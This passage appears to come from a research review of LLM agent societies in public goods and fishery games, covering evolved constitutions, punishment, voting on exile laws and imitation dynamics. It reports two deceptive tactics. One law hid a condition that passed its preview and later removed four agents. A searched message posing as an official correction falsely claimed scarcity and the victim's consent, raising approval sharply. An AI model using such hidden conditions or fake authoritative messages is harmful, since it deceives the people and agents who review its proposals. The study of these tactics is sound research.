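Without a constitution, agents punished most at 0.75, where free-riding hurts nobody, so they were probably not defending cooperation. A simpler motive may be avoiding removal, since the Overseer removes the poorest agent and punishment costs a rival more than it costs the punisher. The paper doesn't report whom agents punished, but the action logs could be checked to see whether they targeted free-riders or agents with similar wealth.

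### Did the threat of punishment matter?

Niranjani and colleagues call costly punishment a core mechanism of the evolved constitution and write that evolution "reliably discovers" it. They give little evidence of reliability, since they print only one evolved list of rules for this game, apparently from one search. The other two evolved constitutions have no comparable rule. The map constitution allows agents to fight back if attacked, and the trading constitution has no punishment.

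Without punishment, and with everything else unchanged, the two sets of control runs at 1.5 would have scored about 0.365 instead of about 0.33. Ending punishment therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the evolved rules' advantage over no constitution, and higher contributions account for the rest.

A threat can work without being carried out, so the lack of punishment doesn't prove that the rule was useless. Whether the threat should deter a selfish agent depends on how many players are left, because each may spend only one token a round. The table assumes that one agent withholds its ten tokens and every other agent punishes it.

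| Players left | Gain from withholding, m = 1.5 | Gain from withholding, m = 0.75 | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 15 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 8.13 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 |

At 1.5, the fine always exceeds the gain from withholding. But because of the cap, the threat fails if two of six agents stop contributing at once. The other four can then reduce each one's payoff by only six tokens, less than the 7.5 that each gains. The fine is also the same for giving nine tokens as for giving none, so an agent that expects to be fined may as well keep everything.

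At 0.75, the threat no longer makes withholding a losing choice once three players remain, because a player who withholds gains 7.5 tokens and loses at most six. Agents still contributed nearly everything. They appear to have withheld only a few dozen of their 1,800 tokens per game, so even if they withheld all of those in the last ten rounds, they contributed most of their tokens in those rounds.

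The Overseer provides a stronger test. When everyone contributes everything, the agents have equal wealth, so an agent that keeps one token in round 10 moves ahead of the others. Under the evolved rule, nobody can punish it until round 11, after the Overseer has removed someone else. The agents' prompt stresses that they must accumulate wealth to survive. Yet in the two original runs that reached the ceiling, the agents together withheld fewer than four tokens in the whole game.

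Agents that ignore such an easy way to survive are probably just following the instruction to contribute ten tokens. The evolved constitution therefore most likely succeeds because of its first rule, with the cap on punishment helping to prevent waste. This is an inference from published totals, and running the first rule alone would test it. If that scored about 0.47, the punishment rule would be unnecessary for this model.

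The rule about announcing contributions might also matter. Madmoun and Lahlou tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 4. The models never cooperated without messages, but coordinated perfectly when they could send them. But Niranjani and colleagues let agents send messages in every condition, so the ability to communicate was not enough for GPT-OSS-120B to cooperate.

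The option to punish may also matter to a model that has not been told to contribute. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams that share a reward, and tested it in a public goods game at different points in training. Contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent when the game had a punishment stage. Without one, they peaked at 81 percent, fell to 31 percent and recovered only to about half. GPT-OSS-120B had the option to punish in the control runs but contributed almost nothing, so the two models seem to respond to it very differently.

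### Why no group voted for punishment

Niranjani and colleagues report that no agent proposed costly punishment by other agents in any of the 30 deliberation runs in the main comparison. They argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. But 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for anyone who contributed too little. The voters were willing to sanction one another, though they assumed somebody else would impose the penalties.

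The figure of 30 also overstates the evidence, because only the ten public goods groups had the punishment action that the evolved rule uses. The trading game has no such action, and agents on the map could only attack or steal. The published breakdown covers only the rules in the final constitutions, so it doesn't show which proposals agents voted down.

The search had far more help than the voters. Its prompt gave the scoring formula, explained why agents gain by free-riding and stated how much an agent gives up to punish another. A second prompt instructed the model that rated constitutions to consider whether they resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. The search could also test dozens of constitutions in full games before selecting one.

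The voters' prompt for proposing rules included none of this. It contained questions about whether agents were being eliminated, whether the constitution had gaps, and how to balance survival and productivity. It also included a summary of results so far, but the voters could not test a rule before adopting it. A fair comparison would give both sides the formula and the list of actions. Even then, a voter who understood the formula might leave punishment out, because each token spent on it reduces both wealth and the score.

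Agents may have other reasons to avoid punishment. In Madmoun and Lahlou's study, one agent declined to punish because doing so might "initiate a cycle of retaliation". GPT-OSS-120B may also be able to predict that punishment sustains cooperation in people, yet not propose it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 experiments based on classic studies of people. The best model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of an effect, but only 0.453 when agents had to produce that effect by acting it out.

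### Do other models punish?

The main evidence that models avoid punishment comes from SanctSim, the 15-round simulation with a choice of pools that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran in early 2025. Agents that chose the pool with sanctions received 20 extra tokens each round, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other agents. Each reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while each punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient.

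Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike the people in the original experiment. The models also differed greatly in how often they free-rode, which the study defines as contributing five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Chose the sanctioning pool | Free-rode | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
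| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

Full cooperation would have paid 52 tokens a round, and universal free-riding would have paid 40. GPT-4o earned the most while almost never punishing. Its preference for rewards looks sensible, since a reward only moves a token while a punishment destroys four. o3-mini on high reasoning had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and earned less than 40 tokens a round.

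Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at cooperating. The o1 models fit that conclusion, but o3-mini contributed more on average with more reasoning, rising from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The results for o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini also come from a single run each.

Results from newer models do not support a general link between reasoning and free-riding. Affonso found that which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was also strongly reciprocal, cooperating 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected.

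*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found similar behaviour in Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Withdrawing cooperation is a form of punishment, but in a public goods game it harms everyone in the group, including contributors.

Some models do use costly punishment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve mostly small open-weight models in a four-player public goods game with no rewards. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 percent of runs and spent a median of 2.5 points per agent per round, out of an endowment of 20.

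The option to punish did not help. Of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, four contributed significantly less in the last round when punishment was available, and contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change. These results may differ from SanctSim's because the models were different, or because agents in SanctSim could reward one another. GPT-OSS-120B also punished without being told to when it had no reward action.

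The same model can also behave differently depending on the length of its memory. In another public goods game, *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B's average reward fell from 1.43 with a history length of 1 to 1.04 with a length of 80. Niranjani and colleagues gave their agents a memory of 25 messages. A shorter memory might have produced more cooperation without any constitution, so both the search and the voters would have had less to improve.

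## When agents' own laws are carried out

The voters in Niranjani and colleagues' study never chose to punish one another, and no program carried out the laws they adopted instead. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, a game in which five agents share a fishery and write their laws as short Python programs. When a law passes, the simulation runs it every round.

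### A lake instead of a pool

A fishery is a commons, or common-pool resource. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) defines this as a resource that is hard to keep people out of and whose yield is "subtractable", meaning that what one user takes is gone for the others. Players in a public goods game cooperate by giving, because they have to create the shared benefit, while users of a commons cooperate by taking less than they could of a benefit that already exists.

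Agents in Rehm's lake face much the same temptation as players in a public goods game. The fish that nobody catches double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. An agent that leaves one fish in a depleted lake adds two fish to the next round, and its equal share of those is 0.4. A token contributed to a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 2 has the same return. Failure is worse in the lake, because fishers who all take too much empty it and starve, whereas players who all refuse to contribute still have their tokens.

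### From proposal to law

The game extends GovSim, a fishing simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), in which even the best model of the time survived in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Rehm's version lasts 12 rounds. An agent needs 7 fish a round, counting both its catch and its savings, or it starves. A round goes as follows:

1. The agents catch fish, up to any legal limit.
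2. They discuss the situation and may propose, amend or repeal laws.
3. The program runs each proposal on a copy of the current game. If the law breaks a rule of the simulation, its author sees the error and may revise it up to twice.
4. Everyone votes. The ballot has a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law changed in the test run, but not the code.
5. Laws with a majority take effect and run again at the start of every later round.

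A law can limit catches, move savings between agents, add to or spend from a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the game. By default, an agent that exceeds its catch limit loses the whole excess. Agents pay nothing to enforce the laws, so the second-order free-rider problem disappears.

Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity. In the two harder versions, the capacity starts at 100 and falls by up to 15 a round.

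| | Capacity settles at | Fish the lake can replace per round | Fish five agents need per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five agents can last 12 rounds if they save some of the early surplus, but a lake that stays at 56 fish can feed only four. Catch limits can't solve this, because the simulation raises any limit that would leave an agent with fewer than 7 fish. Five agents without savings can therefore always take 35 fish between them, whatever the law, so somebody has to leave unless the group has a reserve.

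### What the laws achieved

Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that reach round 12 without anyone starving. Eight models played five runs in each condition. The last two columns show variations on fatal scarcity that Rehm tested separately.

| Successful runs out of five | Abundance, no laws | Abundance, laws | Fatal scarcity, laws | Laws and extended reasoning | Laws and a full treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
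| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All, out of 40 | 21 | 30 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

Under abundance, laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75.0 percent. The p-value is 0.035 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.211 after, so the gain could be due to chance. Under duress, two of the 40 runs succeeded with laws and two without. Under fatal scarcity, the only success among 80 runs came with laws.

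Groups can also fail without overfishing. In the abundance setting without laws, Mistral Large 3's agents never took more fish than the lake could replace, yet on average only 1.6 of the five were left at the end. Some of them evidently starved because they caught too little, even though the lake was well stocked.

The success measure does not count exiled agents as starved. In the one successful run under fatal scarcity, the group had passed a law that removed four of its five members. The result is bleaker when measured by the number of agents still in the game at round 12, which averaged 0.45 per run under fatal scarcity, both with laws and without.

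### The bottleneck at the vote

Rehm attributes much of the failure under scarcity to voting. Agents wrote laws that could have saved part of the group and then rejected them. Across the three levels of scarcity, they proposed 2,171 valid laws:

| Type of law | Proposed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 1,012 | 35.4% |
| Taxes, grants and other transfers | 641 | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 366 | 1.6% |
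| Exile, with nobody removed yet | 98 | 7.1% |
| Other | 54 | 18.5% |

Laws that would exile a specific member made up 16.9 percent of proposals, and only six of the 366 passed. Agents rarely had a target in mind when they wrote such bills. Of the 701 exile bills in all of Rehm's experiments, 689 named no one and gave only a criterion, such as how long an agent had been in the game. The test run then showed whom the criterion selected. Under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own exile bills 66 percent of the time when the ballot listed only other agents, but 19 percent when it listed the bill's author.

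Most of these rejections were sensible because they protected members who didn't need to be removed. Of the 366 bills, 248 came up under abundance or duress, where all five agents could have survived.

The other 118 bills are better evidence of a bottleneck. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one passed. One of the remaining 27 passed, although removing a single agent early enough could have saved the other four. Agents voted for bills that would have removed them 6 percent of the time, and for bills that would have let them stay 18 percent of the time.

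Runs with a late first removal succeeded less often. All seven runs with a first removal in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. Healthier groups may simply have acted earlier, but there is also reason to expect early removal to help, because an overfished lake supports fewer agents.

When Rehm replaced the vote with one agent who decided alone, every valid proposal became law, but only six of 40 runs under fatal scarcity succeeded. These agents also passed slightly fewer laws than majorities did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of voting.

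### Exile in a future emergency

Rehm then tested how much the ballot itself affects the vote, using a law that one group had adopted. When fish run low, the law limits catches and removes any agent whose last catch and savings fall short of 7. Rehm put two versions to individual voters. One set the trigger just above the current stock, so the test run removed an agent and the ballot listed its name. The other set the trigger at 10 fish, well below the current stock, so the test run changed nothing and the ballot listed no effects.

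Voters approved the first version 8 percent of the time and the second 55 percent. Matching laws that protected the same agent instead of removing it had approval rates of 60 and 63 percent. Exile therefore lowered a law's approval by about 52 points when it was immediate, but by only 8 when Rehm deferred it.

The voters had noticed the removal. Two thirds of those who saw the deferred version mentioned it in their reasons. When the ballot showed the code instead of the summary, 80 percent mentioned the removal, and approval of the deferred version fell from 74 to 35 percent. That was still far higher than the 4 percent approval for the immediate version when voters saw its code.

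A follow-up separated the timing from the name:

| Approval | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal in a future emergency | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing mattered more than naming, which mainly affected voters who were themselves at risk. In the deferred case, naming cut voters' approval of their own removal from 54 to 15 percent, but their approval of another agent's removal only from 56 to 51 percent.

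Some of the preference for deferral may be reasonable, because an emergency law may never remove anyone. In the games, 28 of 31 enacted laws that named a victim came from runs where someone was later removed, compared with 24 of 66 deferred laws. The replayed law was also unusually acceptable, since a group had already passed it. In ordinary games without extended reasoning, deferred exile laws passed 7 percent of the time, so the 55 percent shows how much approval of one law can change rather than how often such laws pass.

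### A law that passes its test and fails later

The way the groups adopt rules has a weakness. The ballot lists only what a law would do at the time of the vote, so an author can add a condition that isn't yet true and its effects won't be listed. One Qwen 3.5 122B group passed such a law by five votes to none. The ballot listed every agent as active with a catch limit of 7, but two rounds later the law removed four of them.

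A law can fail even when the agents who wrote it meant no harm. A group of Mistral Small 4 agents adopted a law that paid poor agents without subtracting the money from the treasury. The simulation doesn't allow resources to be created, so it would cancel the payment whenever it came due. The law passed its test because nobody was poor enough to qualify that day. The evolved constitution in the public goods game failed similarly when the multiplier changed.

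A better preview would run each law in several plausible situations, such as a half-empty lake, and list who gains and loses in each. Voters would probably use the information, because adding one true sentence naming the agent at risk cut approval of the deferred exile from 55 to 33 percent.

Other text that voters read can matter even more. On a separate ballot about removing one agent under fatal scarcity, 34 percent accepted their own removal. A paragraph praising sacrifice raised this to 91 percent, and one urging self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The first paragraph also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so the increase reflects more than a change of attitude. In another test, Rehm searched for a message that would change Qwen 3.5 Flash's vote under abundance. A message posing as an official correction falsely claimed that fish were scarce and that the victim had consented.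 It raised approval from 3 to 37 ballots out of 40. A group that votes on laws therefore needs to protect the information on the ballot as well as the vote count.

### Two ways out of scarcity

A treasury and extended reasoning each raised the number of successful runs under fatal scarcity from 1 to 11 of 40, but in very different ways.

The treasury started with 100 units. Five agents together need 35 fish each round, but the lake replaces only 28. The shortfall is 7 per round, or 84 over 12 rounds, which the treasury can cover. Agents responded by proposing fewer exiles and more transfers, with exile bills falling from 147 to 49 and transfer bills rising from 227 to 488. In runs that lasted to round 12, an average of 4.3 agents were still in the game.

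With extended reasoning, the groups passed 62 percent of their proposals, compared with 24 percent without it. They passed 13 percent of the exile laws that named a victim and 56 percent of the deferred ones. Runs that lasted to round 12 ended with an average of 2.2 agents. The success rates were identical, but the number of agents remaining differed greatly.

Reasoning made agents more willing to remove others under fatal scarcity, but not under abundance, where removal was pointless. Rehm compared votes with and without reasoning in five models, on the separate ballots about removing one agent. Under fatal scarcity, reasoning changed 106 votes from no to yes and 24 from yes to no. Under abundance, it changed 38 to yes and 50 to no.

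Passing more laws did not always prevent collapse either. With extended reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash passed 98.5 percent of its proposals, yet all five of its runs collapsed, on average within three rounds. With the treasury and no extended reasoning, all of the same model's agents survived in every run. Most of these models are small or mid-range, and five runs for each are too few to rank them.

### Norms without a program to enforce them

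Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied a fishery where agents vote on norms in ordinary language and enforce them personally. They presented the work at the AAMAS conference in 2026. Ten agents choose how hard to fish, from 0 to 1, without knowing the formula that turns effort into catch. After each round, the fish left in the lake grow by:

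growth = r × fish left × (1 − fish left / capacity)

The fish population grows fastest when the lake is half full. With the published capacity of 300, growth peaks at 15 fish a round in the harsh environment (r = 0.2) and 45 in the rich one (r = 0.6).

Each agent has a personal strategy, which starts as a short altruistic or selfish sentence. Every round, the agent sees what the others did and earned, may punish one of them, revises its strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The agents then vote, and the winning text goes into everyone's prompt. No program checks whether anyone obeys it. A run ends when the lake collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

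To find out what sustained the lake, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the chance to learn from others' results, or both. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| Available to the agents | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learning from others only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure is inferred from the paper's overall average of 21.0, which appears to cover all four conditions equally, judging by the size of the statistical tests. Voting helped, while learning from others added little and apparently reduced the benefit of voting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied neighbours who were doing well in the short term.

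The benefit depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Groups that started selfish lasted longest, at 38.2 rounds. In the rich environment, some groups that started altruistic took too little and starved, as Mistral Large 3's agents seem to have done in Rehm's lake.

In a wider comparison of seven models with both features, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the 50-round limit in the rich environment, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically stopped near round 30. One reason may be that DeepSeek-R1 lowered its recommended effort sooner. In the sample norms, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending full effort, but DeepSeek-R1's norm was down to 0.6 by round 10 and GPT-4o's only by round 30. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may adapt faster.

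### Do self-governing agents avoid sanctions?

Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. Rehm's results suggest that this reluctance is narrower. Agents passed 358 laws limiting catches, which by default confiscate everything above the limit. They also proposed exile in 21 percent of their bills, including 117 times under abundance. But they usually rejected the immediate removal of an identified agent, especially when that agent was the voter.

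However, exile in this game is seldom a punishment. One law removed whoever came last in a list, and another removed the newest members, regardless of how much they had caught. Voters did care about guilt, since their approval of removing another agent fell by 28 points when Rehm told them that removal required a proven violation and a prior warning, two requirements the bill did not meet. Telling them that the removed agent would die lowered approval by only 10 points.

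Rehm's agents also never had to spend their own resources on enforcement, so their laws are weak evidence of whether agents would. Gupta and colleagues' agents could punish one another directly, but the paper doesn't report how often they did, and its only test without punishment used simple rule-based agents, not language models. The prompt mentions a cost to the punisher, but the published parameters set it to zero. The DeepSeek-R1 agents did propose a norm with penalties by round 50, so at least one group considered sanctions without a program to carry them out.

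People in similar situations often enforce their own rules. *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, an earlier version of Ostrom and colleagues' paper, describes fishers, irrigators and herders who monitor one another and penalise those who break agreements. Language models may need help penalising the right players, even if they are willing to punish. Teo tried four labels for the same costly sanction, and the wording did not explain why the models punished the wrong players. A law that specifies the offence and has a program impose the fine would avoid that problem.

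Giving the voters in the public goods game laws of this kind would be a good test of Niranjani and colleagues' explanation. If the voters still left fines out, the explanation would look stronger.

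## What selection by payoff does to cooperation

In the studies discussed so far, a rule survived because it raised a score that researchers had designed or because agents voted for it. A rule can also spread because people copy the instructions of AI agents that earn more than their own. Several studies simulate this copying with strategies that language models write, and nothing in the simulations rewards the welfare of the group. The results depend heavily on the number of players. Free-riding takes over in public goods groups of 64, while cooperation usually wins in two-player games.

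### Copying whoever earns more

In payoff-biased imitation, a player compares its earnings with those of a random other player, and is more likely to adopt the other's strategy if that player earned more. A common version is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco set out in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006):

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

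Here β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the player copies with probability 1/2, and at very high β it always copies anyone who earned more.

Suppose four players have one unit each and the pool doubles. If three contribute, each player gets 1.5 units from the pool, and the free-rider also keeps its own unit, for a total of 2.5. The gap of one unit gives these chances:

| β | Contributor copies the free-rider | Free-rider copies a contributor |
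|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

The two players being compared can also come from different groups. Each player earns 2 in a group where everyone contributes and 1 in a group where nobody does. The contributor is then one unit ahead, so the same percentages favour contributing.

The value of β means little without the unit of payoff. Doubling everyone's payoff has the same effect as doubling β, while adding a fixed amount to everyone's payoff has no effect (*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, 2008).

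### Users who switch to better-paid agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to people who choose an AI model and tell it roughly how to behave. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in plain language, 512 for each combination of model, game and attitude, and translated them into code. The attitude was either collective, prompted with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or selfish, prompted with words such as "opportunistic".

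The public goods game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every player keeps or contributes one unit, and the pool of contributions doubles (k = 2, where k is the multiplier called m elsewhere). Players learn how many others contributed but not which ones, and they cannot communicate.

A population of 512 users then played in groups of 4 or 64 and copied one another's choice of model and attitude by the Fermi rule, with β = 1. The table shows the choices they ended up with when each agent played 16 games per generation. Willis and colleagues found little difference from their main runs, in which each agent played four games per generation.

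| Final share of users | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 12% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 19% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 8% | 66% |
| All collective strategies | 40% | 10% |
| Welfare (0% = nobody contributes, 100% = everybody does) | 63% | 4% |

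With k = 2, every contribution adds one unit to the group's total, so the welfare figure equals the share of choices that were contributions.

In groups of four, 60 percent of users ended up with selfish strategies, yet 63 percent of choices were contributions. Even if the collective strategies always contributed, the selfish ones must have contributed at least 38 percent of the time. Gemini's most typical selfish strategy shows how this can happen. It keeps its unit in the first and last rounds. In between, it may start contributing if at least half the group has contributed, and it then continues as long as it earns at least one unit a round, the amount it would get if nobody contributed.

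In groups of 64 the opposite happened. Ten percent of users still had collective strategies, but only 4 percent of choices were contributions, so even these strategies contributed no more than about 40 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini's typical collective strategy contributes in the first round and stops if fewer than half the group did the same, so among mostly selfish players it contributes once in 20 rounds. Claude's still contributes a quarter of the time when hardly anyone else does, which may be why fewer users kept it.

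Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection:

| β | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| 1 (16 games per generation) | 40% | 63% | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 4% | 1% |

The more readily users copied higher earners, the less they contributed. Group size mattered more, since small groups under the strongest selection still did far better than large groups under the weakest. Welfare also fell in the other two games as groups grew from 4 to 64, from 90 to 14 percent in the one where players harvest a shared resource and from 57 to 23 percent in the one where half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster.

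The fairly good result in small groups is less secure than the poor result in large ones. In an earlier version of the study, from February 2026, the 64 best-paid users kept their strategies and everyone else copied others in proportion to earnings. Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "exploitative" attitude was the most common choice at the end of all 100 public goods runs with groups of four, and welfare was only 20 percent. The copying rule may not be the only cause, because that version also used six models, most of them different from those in the later version. Large groups did badly in both versions, with welfare of 12 percent in the earlier one.

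### Why large groups do worse

Each contributed unit returns k/n to its giver, where n is the group size, so the giver loses a net 0.5 units for each unit contributed in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

Retaliation also becomes weaker. These players cannot fine anyone, so their only response to a free-rider is to stop contributing. Each contribution that somebody withholds costs the free-rider k/n. To cancel what it gained by keeping one unit, the others must withhold:

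(1 − k/n) / (k/n) = n/k − 1 contributions

That is one contribution in a group of four and 31 in a group of 64. The retaliation also hurts every contributor as much as the free-rider. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives this as the reason pairs can sustain cooperation by reciprocity, while groups of three or more cooperate less and less over time. The punishment rules in the constitution studies avoid this problem because a fine affects only the player it targets.

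Willis and colleagues also offer an explanation based on group selection. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, who earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population is collective, an agent in a group of four has about a one in eight chance that all three of its partners are collective. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are collective is below one in nine billion billion.

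Lucky groups cannot be the whole explanation. When groups form at random, contributors and free-riders meet the same mix of partners on average, so in groups of four an agent that always contributes earns half a unit less per round than one that never does, unless its partners react to its choices. Raising the number of games from 4 to 16 also made it much rarer for a collective agent to meet only other collective agents, yet the results hardly changed. Strategies that respond to other players probably matter more, as Gemini's selfish strategy suggests.

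Because k stayed at 2, the simulations do not separate the effect of group size from that of the falling return. With k = 32, a player in a group of 64 would get back half of each unit contributed, just as in the group of four, and one withheld contribution would again be enough to cancel a free-rider's gain. According to *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, studies have found negative, positive and unclear effects of group size, and some researchers argue that larger groups can cooperate more when the benefits don't shrink as members join. The result from Willis and colleagues therefore applies to goods whose return to each member shrinks as the group grows.

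### Advice passed down the generations

An earlier experiment let strategies change as they spread. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had twelve copies of a model play a donor game. Each agent starts with ten units and writes its strategy in one sentence. In each of twelve rounds, the agents form new pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so an agent can gain from giving only through its reputation. The donor sees what the recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner gave before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

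The six richest agents survive to the next generation, so each donation gives a rival for those six places twice what the donor gives up. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions.

Over ten generations, average wealth rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. In the sample strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40 percent in the first generation to 62 percent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 percent to 6 percent.

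Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. Agents in those runs gave an average of 44 and 47 percent in the first generation, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to develop, though five runs are too few to locate such a threshold.

Selection may not be the only cause of these changes in cooperation. In the best run for each model, Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o's were less generous. A model that tends to edit strategies in one direction can move a population that way regardless of which strategies earn the most. The mutation operator caused the same problem in the search for hostile constitutions.

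In a second version, donors could instead spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell sharply |

Claude's figure amounts to about four punishments across five runs, if it covers both of each generation's games. So few punishments could have helped only as a threat. Claude's runs also varied widely, so the improvement may be partly luck. Gemini's agents punished often enough to make themselves poorer. These models are now old, but the results show that the same opportunity to punish can help one population and harm another.

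### Two players at a time

Retaliation is most likely to work in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark on this game. In each round, two players who cooperate earn three points each, and two who defect earn one each. If only one defects, the defector earns five and the cooperator earns nothing. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds.

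Models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and a Moran process then selected among the three attitudes. In each step, twelve players play one another, and the program copies one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its earnings. The copy replaces a random player. The process ends when all twelve have the same attitude. If four players start with each attitude, chance alone would produce an all-aggressive population one time in three.

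*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the benchmark with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows the share of runs in which aggressive players took over. In the second column, the models had criticised and rewritten their strategies. In the third, each action had a 10 percent chance of flipping.

| Model | Plain prompt | After self-criticism | Plain prompt, with errors |
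|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 4% | 16% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4o (2025 study) | 14% | 19% | 16% |

Zúñiga Bolívar's main finding is that when nobody made errors, cooperative players won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral players in the other two. This count is not very informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other in nearly every round, so chance largely decides which of them wins. A more informative result is that aggressive players never took over in more than 27 percent of runs without errors.

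With the plain prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 points a round against one another and about 1.9 against the rest. Cooperative strategies earned about 1.9 against aggressive opponents and nearly 3 against the rest. In a balanced population, a cooperative player averages about 2.59 points and an aggressive one 1.64, so the selection process is 58 percent more likely to copy the cooperative player.

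Self-criticism narrowed the gap, but partly by making aggressive strategies less aggressive. When two of Claude's revised aggressive strategies met, each earned 2.43 points, much closer to the payoff for full cooperation than to the payoff for mutual defection. A takeover by revised "aggressive" strategies is therefore less harmful than the label suggests.

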